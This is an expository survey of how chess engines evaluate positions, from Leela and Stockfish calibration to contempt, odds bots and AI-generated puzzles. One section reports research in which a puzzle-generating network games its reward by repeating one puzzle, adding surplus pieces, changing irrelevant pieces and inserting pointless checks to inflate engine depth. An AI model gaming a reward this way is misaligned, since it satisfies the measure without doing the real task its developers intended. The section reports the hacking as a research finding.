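Stockfish's network copies Leela's scores, Leela's network learned from Leela's games against itself, and the rules of chess decided who won those games. Samuel's footnote applies to any such chain. Scores that agree only with other scores could all be wrong together, so some step in the chain has to use the results of games.

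The results of games enter in three places. First, Leela is trained to predict the result of a game. Second, the search finds checkmates and other exact results that don't depend on any network. Third, Stockfish's developers test a new network over tens or hundreds of thousands of games before they accept it, and a network that matched Leela's scores closely but lost more games would normally fail.

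This ties the evaluation to real results much more firmly than Samuel could, but the tie is weaker for unusual positions. If Leela wrongly scores a certain kind of fortress at +3, training will push Stockfish's network towards +3 as well, and the better the network matches Leela's labels, the more closely it will copy the mistake. Games will reveal the mistake only if such fortresses occur often enough to affect the total score. If both players make the same mistake, it may not show up at all, as with the bishop-and-knight endgame that Texel could not have learned to win.

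### A strong player that could not finish

Ruoss and colleagues took copying a step further and trained a network to choose moves without any search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years to produce. Each label was a chance of winning between 0% and 100%, and the network learned to predict which of 128 equal intervals it fell into. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

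The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so it could not have done this from memory.

Its rating against other programs was only 2299. In a tournament between programs, it rated about 400 points below the Stockfish setting that had produced its labels. It also rated below Leela's value network, which had learned from self-play and played without search, although the two networks differed in many other ways.

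In completely won positions, the program sometimes played moves that made no progress. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and the researchers converted all of these reports to 100%. Mate in three and mate in five therefore got the same label. Other winning moves could also fall into the top interval, which covers everything above about 99.2%. The differences between the network's scores for these moves were then mostly accidental. In one game, a smaller version of the network had a mate in three but played a move that led to mate in five.

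One such detour does no harm. But the network's input did not include the history of the game, so the program could repeat a position by accident, or start one winning plan and switch to another on the next move. The longer it kept switching, the more chances it had to make a real mistake, and it sometimes drew or even lost games it had been certain to win. The researchers suggest that this dithering may be one reason for the program's low rating against other programs, since people tend to resign hopeless positions and programs play on.

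The remedy was to use Stockfish, so the program relied on search to finish its games, although the network itself did not search. If the network gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning, and Stockfish agreed, the program played the one that Stockfish preferred.

Samuel met the same problem in 1959. With two kings against one, his program had stored a winning score for nearly every position, so every path led to another win. He fixed this by slightly reducing the size of a score for each ply of search, so that a nearer win scored higher. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction". The labels in the new experiment also indicated how near a mate was, until the researchers rounded every mate to 100%.

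### Reading what the network has learned

A person can still check each weight in a fitted formula. Österlund could see that the penalty for a queen on b7 was 128 centipawns, guess why, and consider adding a more specific rule about captured pawns. A neural network has no weight labelled "queen on b7". Programmers who use one don't have to define an isolated pawn or choose a penalty for it, but they no longer get a list of the reasons behind a score.

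In return, the network can learn things that nobody managed to write down. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper from the Leela project, shows a fortress in which the project's network finds the only drawing move and evaluates the position as a draw. This is one example that the developers selected, but hand-written evaluations handled fortresses badly.

McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether AlphaZero's network contains ideas that people would recognize. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and calculated the value of many human concepts in each position. Some concepts were the separate parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as mobility, threats and king safety. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

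For each position, they also recorded the 16,384 numbers that each layer of the network produces. They then looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts the concept in new positions. If the prediction is accurate, the layer contains information about the concept in a simple form. As controls, they tried to predict each concept directly from the board and to predict random numbers from the layers.

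Researchers could predict many human concepts more accurately from the layers of AlphaZero's network than from the board, so the network was calculating something related to them. Many of these concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, and a second training run developed in much the same way. The researchers also tried to predict v, AlphaZero's estimate of the result, from human concepts. Material was the most important concept early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. AlphaZero learned much of what Shannon had listed without being given any piece values or human games.

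The researchers acknowledge that these tests show only correlation. A layer may contain enough information to work out king safety even if that information doesn't affect the choice of move. The predictions were also incomplete, so AlphaZero's version of a concept may differ from the human one in ways that matter. The method can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. The researchers began looking for new ones, and in a later experiment, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters improved after studying concepts taken from AlphaZero.

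Recognizing a concept inside a network doesn't give a programmer a way to correct it. If Stockfish's old formula overvalued mobility, a developer could lower its weight and test the result. With NNUE, the developer has to change the inputs, the training positions or the labels, retrain the network, and check in its games whether the mistake is gone.

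## Fixing what the score means and who the opponent is

Texel's formula turns a score of +100 centipawns into an expected score of 0.66, Stockfish's model gives 0.75, and Lichess's formula gives 0.59. All three can be right because they come from games between different players. Nobody can tell how likely a win is from a centipawn score without knowing who is playing. The best move can also depend on who is playing, and on how many points each result is worth.

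### What +1.00 means

A score of +1.00 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. After Stockfish adopted a neural network, its scores no longer had a fixed relation to the value of a pawn, and they drifted from one release to the next. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) lists the score at which Stockfish had an even chance of winning against itself: 113 centipawns in June 2020, 115 a year later, 134 in April 2022 and 167 in July 2022.

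In version 15.1, released in December 2022, Stockfish's developers redefined +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. They calibrate this with games in which each player has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Leela can report scores on the same scale. The old meaning still roughly holds at the start of a game. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) puts the value of one of White's centre pawns in the starting position at about 1.00.

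If Stockfish wins half its games from +1.00, the expected score depends on how many of the others it draws. Let x be the score in pawns, W the chance of winning and L the chance of losing. With the constant from the latest fit, for positions with 58 points of material left on the board, the model is:

```
W(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.199))
L(x) = W(−x)
expected score = W + ½ · (1 − W − L)
```

At x = 1 the exponent is zero, so W is 0.5. L is about 1 in 23,000, so almost exactly half the games are draws. The expected score is 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75. At x = 0, each side wins 0.7% of the games and 98.7% are draws.

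Lichess converts a score of c centipawns with a simpler formula:

```
Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 · c))
```

For 100 centipawns, e^(−0.368) is 0.692, and 100/1.692 is 59.1%. Lichess describes this as the chance of winning, but it makes sense as an expected score, because the formula gives 50% at an evaluation of zero and the two players cannot each win half their games if they ever draw. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) describes the same ambiguity in AlphaZero and in early versions of Leela. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

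Lichess fitted its formula to games between players with Lichess ratings of 2300, but grandmasters make better use of an advantage. In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, the blogger jk_182 analysed about 4,500 recent games, kept those between closely matched players with at least one player rated over 2500, and refitted the constant in the formula. The constant rose from 0.00368208 to 0.007545, which gives an expected score of 0.68 at an evaluation of +1.00.

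| Stockfish's score | Stockfish against itself | Grandmasters | Players rated 2300 on Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| +1.00 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| +1.50 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| +2.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The comparison is approximate because the fits used different versions of Stockfish. But it suggests that a small advantage is worth less between two strong programs than between two people, because the program with the worse position usually manages to draw. A large advantage is worth more, because the program that has it almost always wins. Even grandmasters sometimes fail to win from such positions, and jk_182 found that the refitted formula overestimates their results when the advantage is about +3.00 or more.

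The curves also show why equal centipawn losses can have very different consequences. By the Lichess formula, a player loses 25 percentage points by going from 0.00 to −3.00, but fewer than five by going from +10.00 to +7.00.

### Refitting the scale

Each new network can change the relation between Stockfish's internal numbers and its results, so the developers refit the model from time to time:

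1. Collect games between recent development versions of almost equal strength.
2. For each position, record the program's score, the material left on the board and the result of the game.
3. Fit a curve that gives the chance of winning for each score and amount of material.
4. Find the internal value at which the chance of winning is 50%, and display it as +1.00.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a September 2026 refit that used 109 million positions from about two million games. With 58 points of material on the board, the internal value for a 50% chance of winning fell from 385 to 304. With 17 points left, it is 344 in the new fit, so the same internal value corresponds to a higher chance of winning when more pieces remain.

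The developers estimate that a position that previously showed about +0.78 now shows +1.00. The change affects only the displayed numbers, and Stockfish still chooses the same moves. If Lichess put the new scores into its old formula, a player's expected score in such a position would rise from 57.1% to 59.1%, even though neither the position nor Stockfish's internal evaluation of it had changed.

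This adjustment was much larger than the previous two, which raised the value from 372 to 377 in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025) and from 377 to 385 in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). The new network of 19 August may be the reason, since all the games used for the September refit came from versions made after it, but the developers don't claim this.

### What a draw is worth

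Suppose a program can choose between two moves. Move A guarantees a draw. Move B wins 40% of the time and loses 60%.

| Points for a win, draw and loss | Move A | Move B | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ½, 0 (normal scoring) | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| 1, 0, 0 (only a win helps) | 0 | 0.4 | B |
| 3, 1, 0 (as in football leagues) | 1 | 1.2 | B |

The position and the program's predictions are the same in all three rows. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, B is better whenever a draw counts less than 0.4. Under football scoring a draw is worth a third of a win, so B is better.

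The exact definition of the best move mostly avoids this problem. Perfect players know the result in advance, so they only need to prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. Normal scoring and football scoring both rank the results in that order, so they give the same best moves. A program that has to estimate its chances also needs a measure of how much better one result is than another.

Football scoring also weakens an assumption behind minimax, that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two players who draw share 2 points, but a decisive game is worth 3. Both would therefore rather toss a coin for the win, averaging 1.5 points each, than agree to a draw for 1 point each.

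Leela's users can set the value of a draw. A win is +1, a loss is −1, and a draw is normally 0. Setting a draw to −1 makes it as bad as a loss for White, which suits an Armageddon game, a tie-break in which a draw counts as a win for Black. Leela's developers first added such a setting in 2020, but it had little effect on the program's choice of openings. It also didn't work well because White had too little chance of beating a strong modern program from the starting position. In the developers' 2023 version, users can also tell Leela how strong the players are.

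### A draw worth nine pawns

A language model changed the value of a draw for itself in experiments reported in *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026). The experiments tested how well AI agents improve with experience when their underlying networks stay fixed. In the main chess condition, each model played 16 training games per round against weakened versions of Stockfish 16. It then reviewed those games and could rewrite the programs and notes it would use in the next round.

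The experiment used normal scoring, except that a game that reached 300 plies counted as a loss for the model, which is not a rule in the Laws of Chess.

Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote its own chess engine and improved it from round to round. One of its games reached the limit and scored zero. In the next version, the model raised the engine's value for a draw as the limit approached, from 60 centipawns at ply 170 to 900 at ply 280. By then the engine would choose a draw over continuing the game with an eight-pawn lead.

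This rule made sense in the experiment, although in ordinary chess it would throw away won positions. A draw was worth half a point and an unfinished game nothing, so with 20 plies left, playing on was worthwhile only if the engine had at least about an even chance of giving checkmate in time. The engine's evaluation of the pieces didn't account for the limit, and the new draw value roughly made up for that.

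In a later game the engine held a draw from move 114 until Stockfish made a mistake on move 124, then won by checkmate on move 136, 29 plies before the limit. Singh and colleagues attribute the win to Stockfish's mistake and say the rule kept the game going until then. One game isn't enough to tell how much the rule helped in general. Claude Fable 5's score in games it never reviewed rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% in the last five rounds, but the model had also made many other changes to its engine.

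### Contempt

Minimax assumes that the opponent will always find the best reply. Suppose White has a safe move, C, that scores 0.55 on average against this opponent, and a risky move, D, that sets a trap. D loses if Black finds the one correct reply and wins otherwise. Minimax gives D the value of a loss and chooses C. But if Black finds the reply with probability p, D's expected score is 1 − p, so D is better when p is below 0.45. The mathematician Norbert Wiener also remarked on the advantage of knowing one's opponent.

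Chess programmers use the word *contempt* for a setting that makes a program play as if its opponent were weaker. In the simplest version, a program with a contempt of 20 centipawns scores a draw as −20 for itself. If it can either repeat the position for a draw or play on with a score of −10, it plays on. Without contempt, it would take the draw. A negative setting makes the program seek draws, which is useful against a stronger opponent.

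Stockfish's developers set its default contempt to 20 centipawns in January 2018. They wanted to stop the program from simplifying too quickly when it was very slightly behind, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (2018). In November they raised the default to 24 to top the rating lists and produce more interesting games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847* (2018), which recommends the highest value that does not weaken the program against a copy with no contempt. A program can gain on a rating list by turning draws against weaker programs into wins, even if it gains nothing against its equals.

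The developers removed the contempt option in June 2021. They had tried hard to make it work with the neural network, but "nothing really worked" (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, 2021). The version without it won 6,228 and lost 6,175 of 72,904 fast games, so removing it didn't weaken the engine against an equal opponent. These tests didn't measure contempt's effect against weaker opponents.

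Claude Opus 5, another of the models that Singh and colleagues tested, wrote a contempt rule that depended on the score. A draw counted as −90 when its engine was at least 250 centipawns ahead and as +120 when it was at least 250 behind. In one game, the engine was 663 centipawns behind when it gave away its queen to force stalemate and save half a point. An engine that valued a draw at 0 would also have preferred stalemate there, so the game doesn't show that the rule was necessary.

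Leela's contempt setting instead uses the players' ratings, which the user enters, to adjust the program's predicted wins, draws and losses. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes setting the opponent's rating 400 points lower and asking Leela for openings that maximize the chances of winning. Leela then looks for sharper play, and how much sharper depends on the rating difference.

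*Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* analyzes one game under different settings. When the author set both players' ratings to 2800, Leela predicted fewer draws, because even the best human players make more mistakes than Leela. When the author lowered White's rating to 2700, Black's predicted chances of winning rose, although the positions were the same. The adjustment models the players only partially, because Leela still searches at full strength and its predictions can depend on tactics that neither player would see.

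### Starting without a queen

In *odds chess*, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. A player who starts without a queen almost certainly loses against perfect play after any first move. If so, every first move has an exact value of −1, and the exact definition can't help the player choose. The player can avoid losing only if the opponent makes mistakes.

Leela's developers began with ordinary networks and the contempt setting. For knight odds, they suggested setting the players' rating to around 2700 and Leela's advantage to 250 points. As they removed more pieces, the program played worse. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network had particular trouble with missing bishops. It seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still on the board, and gave too little weight to the pawn weaknesses that resulted from their absence.

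A network trained specially for odds games did much better. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, in which Leela started each game without a knight. Leela won 14 of the 18 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

The odds bots have since played more than a million games on Lichess, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* counts about 698,000 of them at queen odds. In an early 2026 challenge, the bot started without its queen and its human opponent without a knight, so the bot began six points behind in material. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his own computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games.

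Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives Kaufman's account of the results. At three minutes per player, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. Nobody else finished ahead at that speed. Opponents needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the bot, so they often ran short of time. Kaufman expects the bot's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute, and the results so far don't show that it could do as well in slow games.

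The bot gets these results with moves that an ordinary program would reject. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this makes its position worse. Exchanges usually help the player with more material, because fewer pieces remain to create threats. Leela also chooses pawn formations that people have little experience with. Sadler observes that in odds games Leela may have to give up another pawn or two to create winning chances.

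### Search-contempt

More thinking time can make an ordinary program worse at odds chess. Leela searches as AlphaZero does, so it spends most of its visits on the best moves it has found for each side. After a short search, it may still score a trap as if the opponent will fall into it. After a longer search, it has found the correct reply and scores the trap as if the opponent will play it, so it stops setting traps.

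Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposed a change that applies only to the opponent's moves:

1. Search normally until a position with the opponent to move has received a fixed number of visits.
2. Record how those visits are divided among the opponent's replies.
3. Choose the reply on every later visit at random, in the recorded proportions.
4. Go on searching normally wherever it is the program's own turn.

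Suppose the limit is ten visits, and a natural-looking reply has received seven and the correct reply three. On a scale from −1 to +1, the natural reply is worth +0.6 to the program and the correct one −0.8. An ordinary search moves more of its visits to the correct reply, and the trap's average value falls towards −0.8. Search-contempt keeps the proportions at 70% and 30%, so it values the trap at 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8, or +0.18. The program can search its own moves at length while still assuming that the opponent searches only briefly.

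Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search won | Search-contempt won |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With ordinary search, the program won more often at 800 positions than at 20,000. Leela's developers had therefore limited its search to around 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Joshi's figures support his explanation, because the two columns differed only in how the search treated the opponent's moves. His table doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games, so the exact percentages may not hold for other players. But he reports that the bots gained about 150 rating points against people online after they started using the method.

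The recorded visits are a crude model of a person because they show only the moves Leela's own network would consider at first. A program could instead use a model trained to predict human moves.

### The case for ignoring the opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects the opponent to choose rock should always choose paper. An opponent who notices this can win every time with scissors. A player who chooses at random, with equal probabilities, cannot be exploited but gives up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

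Chess has no hidden choices, so a perfect player doesn't need to act at random, but the argument for safety is similar. A move that preserves the exact value of a position guarantees at least that result against every opponent. White doesn't need to know Black's rating, style or state of mind, and a wrong guess about them can't lower the guaranteed result. With move D, the trap, White relies on such a guess. If White expects Black to find the correct reply 30% of the time but Black actually finds it 90% of the time, White scores 0.1 on average instead of the 0.55 available from the safe move.

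Joshi also used search-contempt in games Leela played against itself, to make the training games more varied. In one level position from his paper, ordinary search chose a sound rook move that kept the balance, while search-contempt chose a pawn push. The network's quick evaluation of the resulting position was about even, at 0.004, but the objective value was −0.82 and White was losing. The assumption that Black would reply carelessly was wrong because both sides were equally strong.

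A wrong model of the opponent doesn't always hurt play so much. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a contributor says the odds bots were far better at odds play than any normal engine in tests against bots trained on human games. Their advantage was probably smaller against traditional engines, but still clear. A player who starts so far behind has little to lose by departing from sound play.

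The guarantee also requires exact values. A program that relies on estimates can choose a losing move while trying to play safely, so ignoring who the opponent is protects it only from misjudging the opponent. In a drawn position, the guarantee is only half a point, which may be a poor result against a much weaker player.

With exact values, a program can combine the two approaches. It first discards every move that worsens the result it can guarantee, then chooses the remaining move that this opponent is most likely to answer badly. If its model of the opponent is wrong, it still gets that result. A player who started without a queen can't use this method, because every move loses against perfect play, so the first step discards nothing.

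## Defining the moves that people call good

Players call moves natural, surprising, beautiful or instructive for reasons that have little to do with the result, and a natural move can still lose. Several research groups have tried to make a computer recognize these qualities. They had to replace each quality with something countable, as Shannon did when he counted weak pawns. Shannon's successors could check their choices of what to count against the results of games, but a game's result doesn't show whether a move was beautiful.

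### Natural moves

A natural move is roughly one that a person is likely to play. This is the easiest of these qualities to compute, because chess sites have recorded enormous numbers of human games. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues designed the program Maia to imitate human players rather than beat them. Such a model estimates how likely players of a given strength are to choose each legal move.

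Even a perfect model would often predict the wrong move. Suppose 55% of club players recapture with a pawn in some position and 45% with a knight. The best prediction is the pawn capture, and it is wrong in 45% of the games. The more players differ in their choices, the smaller the share of moves that any model can predict.

*Zugwise* (Trippen, 2026) uses such a model to detect errors in reading scoresheets, on which tournament players write down their moves by hand. Software that reads these sheets can mistake one legal move for another, and it then interprets every later move from the wrong position. Trippen's program looks for signs that the players did not make the moves it has read. If a queen can be taken for nothing on three moves in a row and neither player reacts, a reading error is more likely than both players overlooking the capture.

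The program ranks possible corrections without regard to which move is better, because club players make bad moves and ranking good moves higher would tend to remove real blunders from the record. Trippen instead used a Maia-style model trained on about 8.4 million positions from 120,000 online games, and compared each candidate with the handwriting again. When the right move was among the candidates, these two changes together raised the share of cases in which it ranked first from 58.8% to 78.0%. Trippen also tested a limited engine evaluation, but the tests didn't confirm that it helped the ranking.

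One game in the collection shows what this approach can miss. A player resigned by deliberately capturing a queen and allowing checkmate. From the position alone, it looks as if someone misread the handwritten move. Only the handwriting and the rest of the record show that the player made the capture.

### A formula for surprise

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make a neural network compose puzzles that players would find creative. A puzzle is a position in which the solver has to find the best move. Drawing on chess books, they divided creativity into novelty, counter-intuitiveness and beauty. They also wanted each puzzle to have only one solution.

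The test for a single solution converts engine scores into winning chances, on a scale from −1 to +1. A position passes if its best move leads the second-best by at least 0.5. With Lichess's conversion formula, a best move scored at +3.00 and a second-best at 0.00 are 0.502 apart, so the position just passes.

To measure counter-intuitiveness, the researchers assumed that a short search resembles a player's intuition and a long search comes closer to the truth. A surprising move is then one that an engine finds only after searching deeply. They collected 60 positions that they considered counter-intuitive and 65 that they did not, and looked for a weighted sum of engine statistics that ranked the first group above the second. In the version they chose, only two statistics had weights other than zero. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles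 with Diffusion Models*, a follow-up project, write the score as

```
score = 0.8 · d/50 − 0.1 · v/9
```

Here d is the depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution, up to a maximum of 50, and v is the value of any piece the solution captures. A position counts as counter-intuitive if its score is above 0.1. If the first move captures nothing, the position qualifies when Stockfish needs a depth of at least 7 to find that move. If the move captures a queen, the depth must be at least 13, since taking a queen is seldom surprising.

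Feng and colleagues tested the score on 41 positions they had not used to fit it, and it reached an average precision of 0.74. Average precision is 1 if every counter-intuitive position ranks above every other position, and a random order would give a little over 0.5. The researchers chose this version of the score over two others because it did best on those same 41 positions, so 0.74 may be slightly too high.

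Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with how difficult a puzzle was for users, but only 0.02 with how popular it was. The score also depends on the engine, since the same depth means different things in different versions of Stockfish. A puzzle could therefore become more or less "surprising" after an update.

### How the generator exploited the reward

The researchers first trained the network on about 4.4 million Lichess puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to make it more likely to generate positions that earned high rewards. A position earned 1 if it had a single, counter-intuitive solution, 0 if it was legal but did not meet both requirements, and −2 if it was illegal.

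After several hundred steps the average reward was close to 1, and the network was producing the same puzzle over and over. Each copy passed both tests. With more training, the output became mostly illegal positions.

When the researchers increased the bonus for unpredictable output, the network crowded the board with pieces, and the average reward never rose above 0. They then required each new position to differ from earlier ones. The network changed pieces irrelevant to the solution and kept the same tactic. It also gained reward by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. Such positions can be legal, because pawns promote, but they rarely occur in real games. At one stage, more than 30% of the generated positions had more pieces of some type than a player starts with.

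The final version had several constraints:

- The arrangement of pieces had to differ enough from those of earlier puzzles.
- The first move of the solution had to differ as well.
- The network had to have been sufficiently uncertain while it generated the position.
- A position with too many pieces of one kind earned nothing, which reduced the share of such positions to about 5%.
- The network paid a penalty for moving too far from what it had learned from the Lichess puzzles, and 100,000 good Lichess puzzles went into the training as examples.

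The network could also exploit Stockfish by letting the defender give a series of pointless checks. The engine has to search through these checks before it reaches the point of the solution, so d rises, which raises the score. For a person solving the puzzle, the checks only add more to calculate. The researchers put some of their engine-resistant positions in a separate part of their published booklet.

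With the constraints in place, 2.5% of the network's positions passed both tests, compared with 0.22% before reinforcement learning and 2.1% of Lichess's own puzzles. Nearly all of the gain came from more positions being counter-intuitive, while the share with a single solution stayed around 20%.

The trained network stopped producing puzzles with certain checkmate patterns: Anastasia's mate, the hook mate and the double bishop mate. None of the training puzzles with these patterns scored above 0.1, so the network had no good examples to build on. Selkee and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their network for particular themes and comparing each puzzle only with others on the same theme.

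The researchers' own reward gave 1 point to any position that passed the basic checks, including a single solution and the right theme, plus 20 times the counter-intuitiveness score. As a side effect, the network again drifted towards similar puzzles in the first run. In the second run, the researchers chose the best move at random and made the network build a position around it, which forced the solutions to vary.

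| | Positions with one solution | Counter-intuitive share of these | Positions passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.69% | 0.93% | 0.41% |
| First run | 38.02% | 2.23% | 0.85% |
| Second run | 66.15% | 0.36% | 0.23% |

In the second run, the average counter-intuitiveness score of the positions that had one solution and the right theme rose slightly, from below 0.0075 to above 0.0085, while the share scoring above the threshold of 0.1 fell by more than half. This may be because an average score of 0.0085 adds only 0.17 points to the reward, so the network could gain much more by passing the basic checks more often than by making typical puzzles a little more surprising. The researchers mainly wanted puzzles that matched the user's request, and by that standard the run succeeded. But a collection of puzzles is memorable because of its few best examples,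 which can become rarer even when the average score rises.

### Detecting beauty

Feng and colleagues wrote programs to detect themes that chess authors admire, such as the attacking withdrawal, in which a piece retreats to attack. They used the programs to sort the finished puzzles and left beauty out of the reward.

An early version of the detector flagged a rook that had moved back to prevent checkmate. After the researchers excluded such cases, it flagged a bishop that had retreated because it was under attack. They excluded that kind of retreat too, but the improved detector still accepted a knight retreat that fitted every rule and was not central to the puzzle. The researchers found no way to define when a theme was central to a position, much as earlier programmers could not list every exception to the advice in chess books.

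### What the experts thought

Eight experts with Lichess ratings of 2000 to 2400 rated ten puzzles from each of four sources from 0 to 3. One set came directly from the trained network and contained the highest-scoring puzzles on each theme. Another came from the booklet, for which strong players had picked candidates from the 50 highest-scoring puzzles on each theme.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism | Difficulty |
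|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 | 2.60 |
| Booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 | 2.39 |
| Network, chosen by score | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 | 2.59 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 | 2.41 |

The booklet, whose puzzles people had selected, did better than the books on creativity, fun and counter-intuitiveness. The puzzles that the computer chose by score did not beat the books, but they beat the Lichess puzzles on all three, so the reward captured something that people value.

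Even that lead is uncertain, because the difference in creativity is only 0.09 points and the standard deviations are 0.25 and 0.39. The book puzzles also had to pass the computer's tests for a single solution and counter-intuitiveness to enter the comparison, which excluded any whose appeal the tests could not detect.

Three well-known chess authors reviewed the booklet in more detail: Amatzia Avni, an international master of chess composition, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were generally positive but found some puzzles trivial and others unrealistic. Levitt thought the endgame compositions were not yet good enough to win prizes.

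All three admired one puzzle. White has two active rooks near the black king and a queen far away on a7. The solution is a rook check that leaves both rooks open to capture. After Black takes one, White moves the queen back to the corner at a1, where it joins the attack along the long diagonal. Black takes the second rook, but White's queen and bishop are enough to win. Avni said a player would not think of the rook check first.

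The reviewers rarely agreed on their other favourites, and their standards differed. Sadler likes positions that could arise from sensible play by both sides, and he loses interest if a complicated solution wins only a pawn. Avni wants a puzzle that isn't obvious but isn't so hard that it frustrates the solver. Levitt looked for paradox, geometry and depth.

Books by Avni and Levitt had also supplied some of the examples that Feng and colleagues used to fit their score. The reward therefore partly summarized the two men's tastes, which differed. Other experts disagreed about whole themes. Some consider a long king march across the board creative because players normally avoid it, while others find it dull because it takes so much calculation.

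### Instructive moves

A teacher needs to say whether a move is good and why. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do both. They gave the models 325 positions, each with a move to explain to an intermediate player. They chose 200 of these positions because Maia-2, a successor to Maia, predicted that people would go wrong in them. A model of human play is useful here because the move it predicts may be a common mistake.

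The researchers judged how good each move was by comparing it with Stockfish's choice. The same loss in centipawns matters far more in an even position than in a won one, so they converted the scores into winning chances with Lichess's formula and took the difference. The last two columns below were calculated with that formula.

| Label | Loss in winning chances | Pawns lost from a level position | Pawns lost from +5.00 |
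|---|---|---|---|
| Good | up to 10 points | up to 1.1 | up to 1.8 |
| Inaccuracy | 10 to 20 points | 1.1 to 2.3 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| Mistake | 20 to 30 points | 2.3 to 3.8 | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| Blunder | over 30 points | over 3.8 | over 4.3 |

The conversion makes losses in different positions easier to compare, but someone still has to choose how much loss is acceptable. A player who gives away a pawn from a level position loses 9.1 points, so the move still counts as good, although a grandmaster might well call it a mistake.

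Sixty of the 325 moves were inaccuracies, and the researchers left them out when they tested the models' verdicts. They explain that human annotators "routinely disagree with the engine at this margin", often for sound practical reasons. For example, a person may prefer a slightly worse move because the resulting position is easier to play. All but one of the 60 came from the positions selected with Maia-2. Excluding these moves makes the test fairer, but it removes many of the cases where human and engine standards are most likely to differ.

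Of the remaining 265 moves, 224 were good, so a commentator that praised every move would be right 84.5% of the time without understanding anything. The language model GPT-5.4, without an engine, called 39 moves bad, close to the true number of 41, but most of those 39 were good. With access to Stockfish and other chess tools, it identified all 41 bad moves and mislabeled two good moves as bad.

Explaining the moves was harder. For 125 positions, the researchers split expert commentary into separate points, such as a threat or a plan, and counted how many each model mentioned. GPT-5.4 covered 44.6% of the points without tools and 44.0% with them. Other models improved with tools, but the best reached only 60.9%. An engine can confirm facts about a move, such as that it attacks a bishop, but it can't determine which of them a student most needs to hear.

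The count of expert points is a limited standard. The points for each position come from a single expert source, so a model gets no credit for explaining a different but equally sound idea. It also loses no credit for surrounding the important points with true but useless remarks. Two experienced players checked 25 of the lists, and one considered 92% of them complete while the other considered 88% complete.

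People also disagreed about matters that look more factual. Four players, who could see the board and engine analysis, judged whether 50 claims from the commentaries were correct. Pairs of players agreed between 73% and 91% of the time. GPT-5.4, the automatic judge, agreed with individual players 69% to 83% of the time. A higher figure would be hard to interpret, because the players disagreed with each other about as often.

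### When the experts learn from the machine

These projects try to match the judgement of strong players, but that judgement can improve. In the experiment in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, four grandmasters improved after studying concepts taken from AlphaZero. A program trained beforehand to agree with them about which moves were good or bad could have learned to reject ideas that they later found useful.

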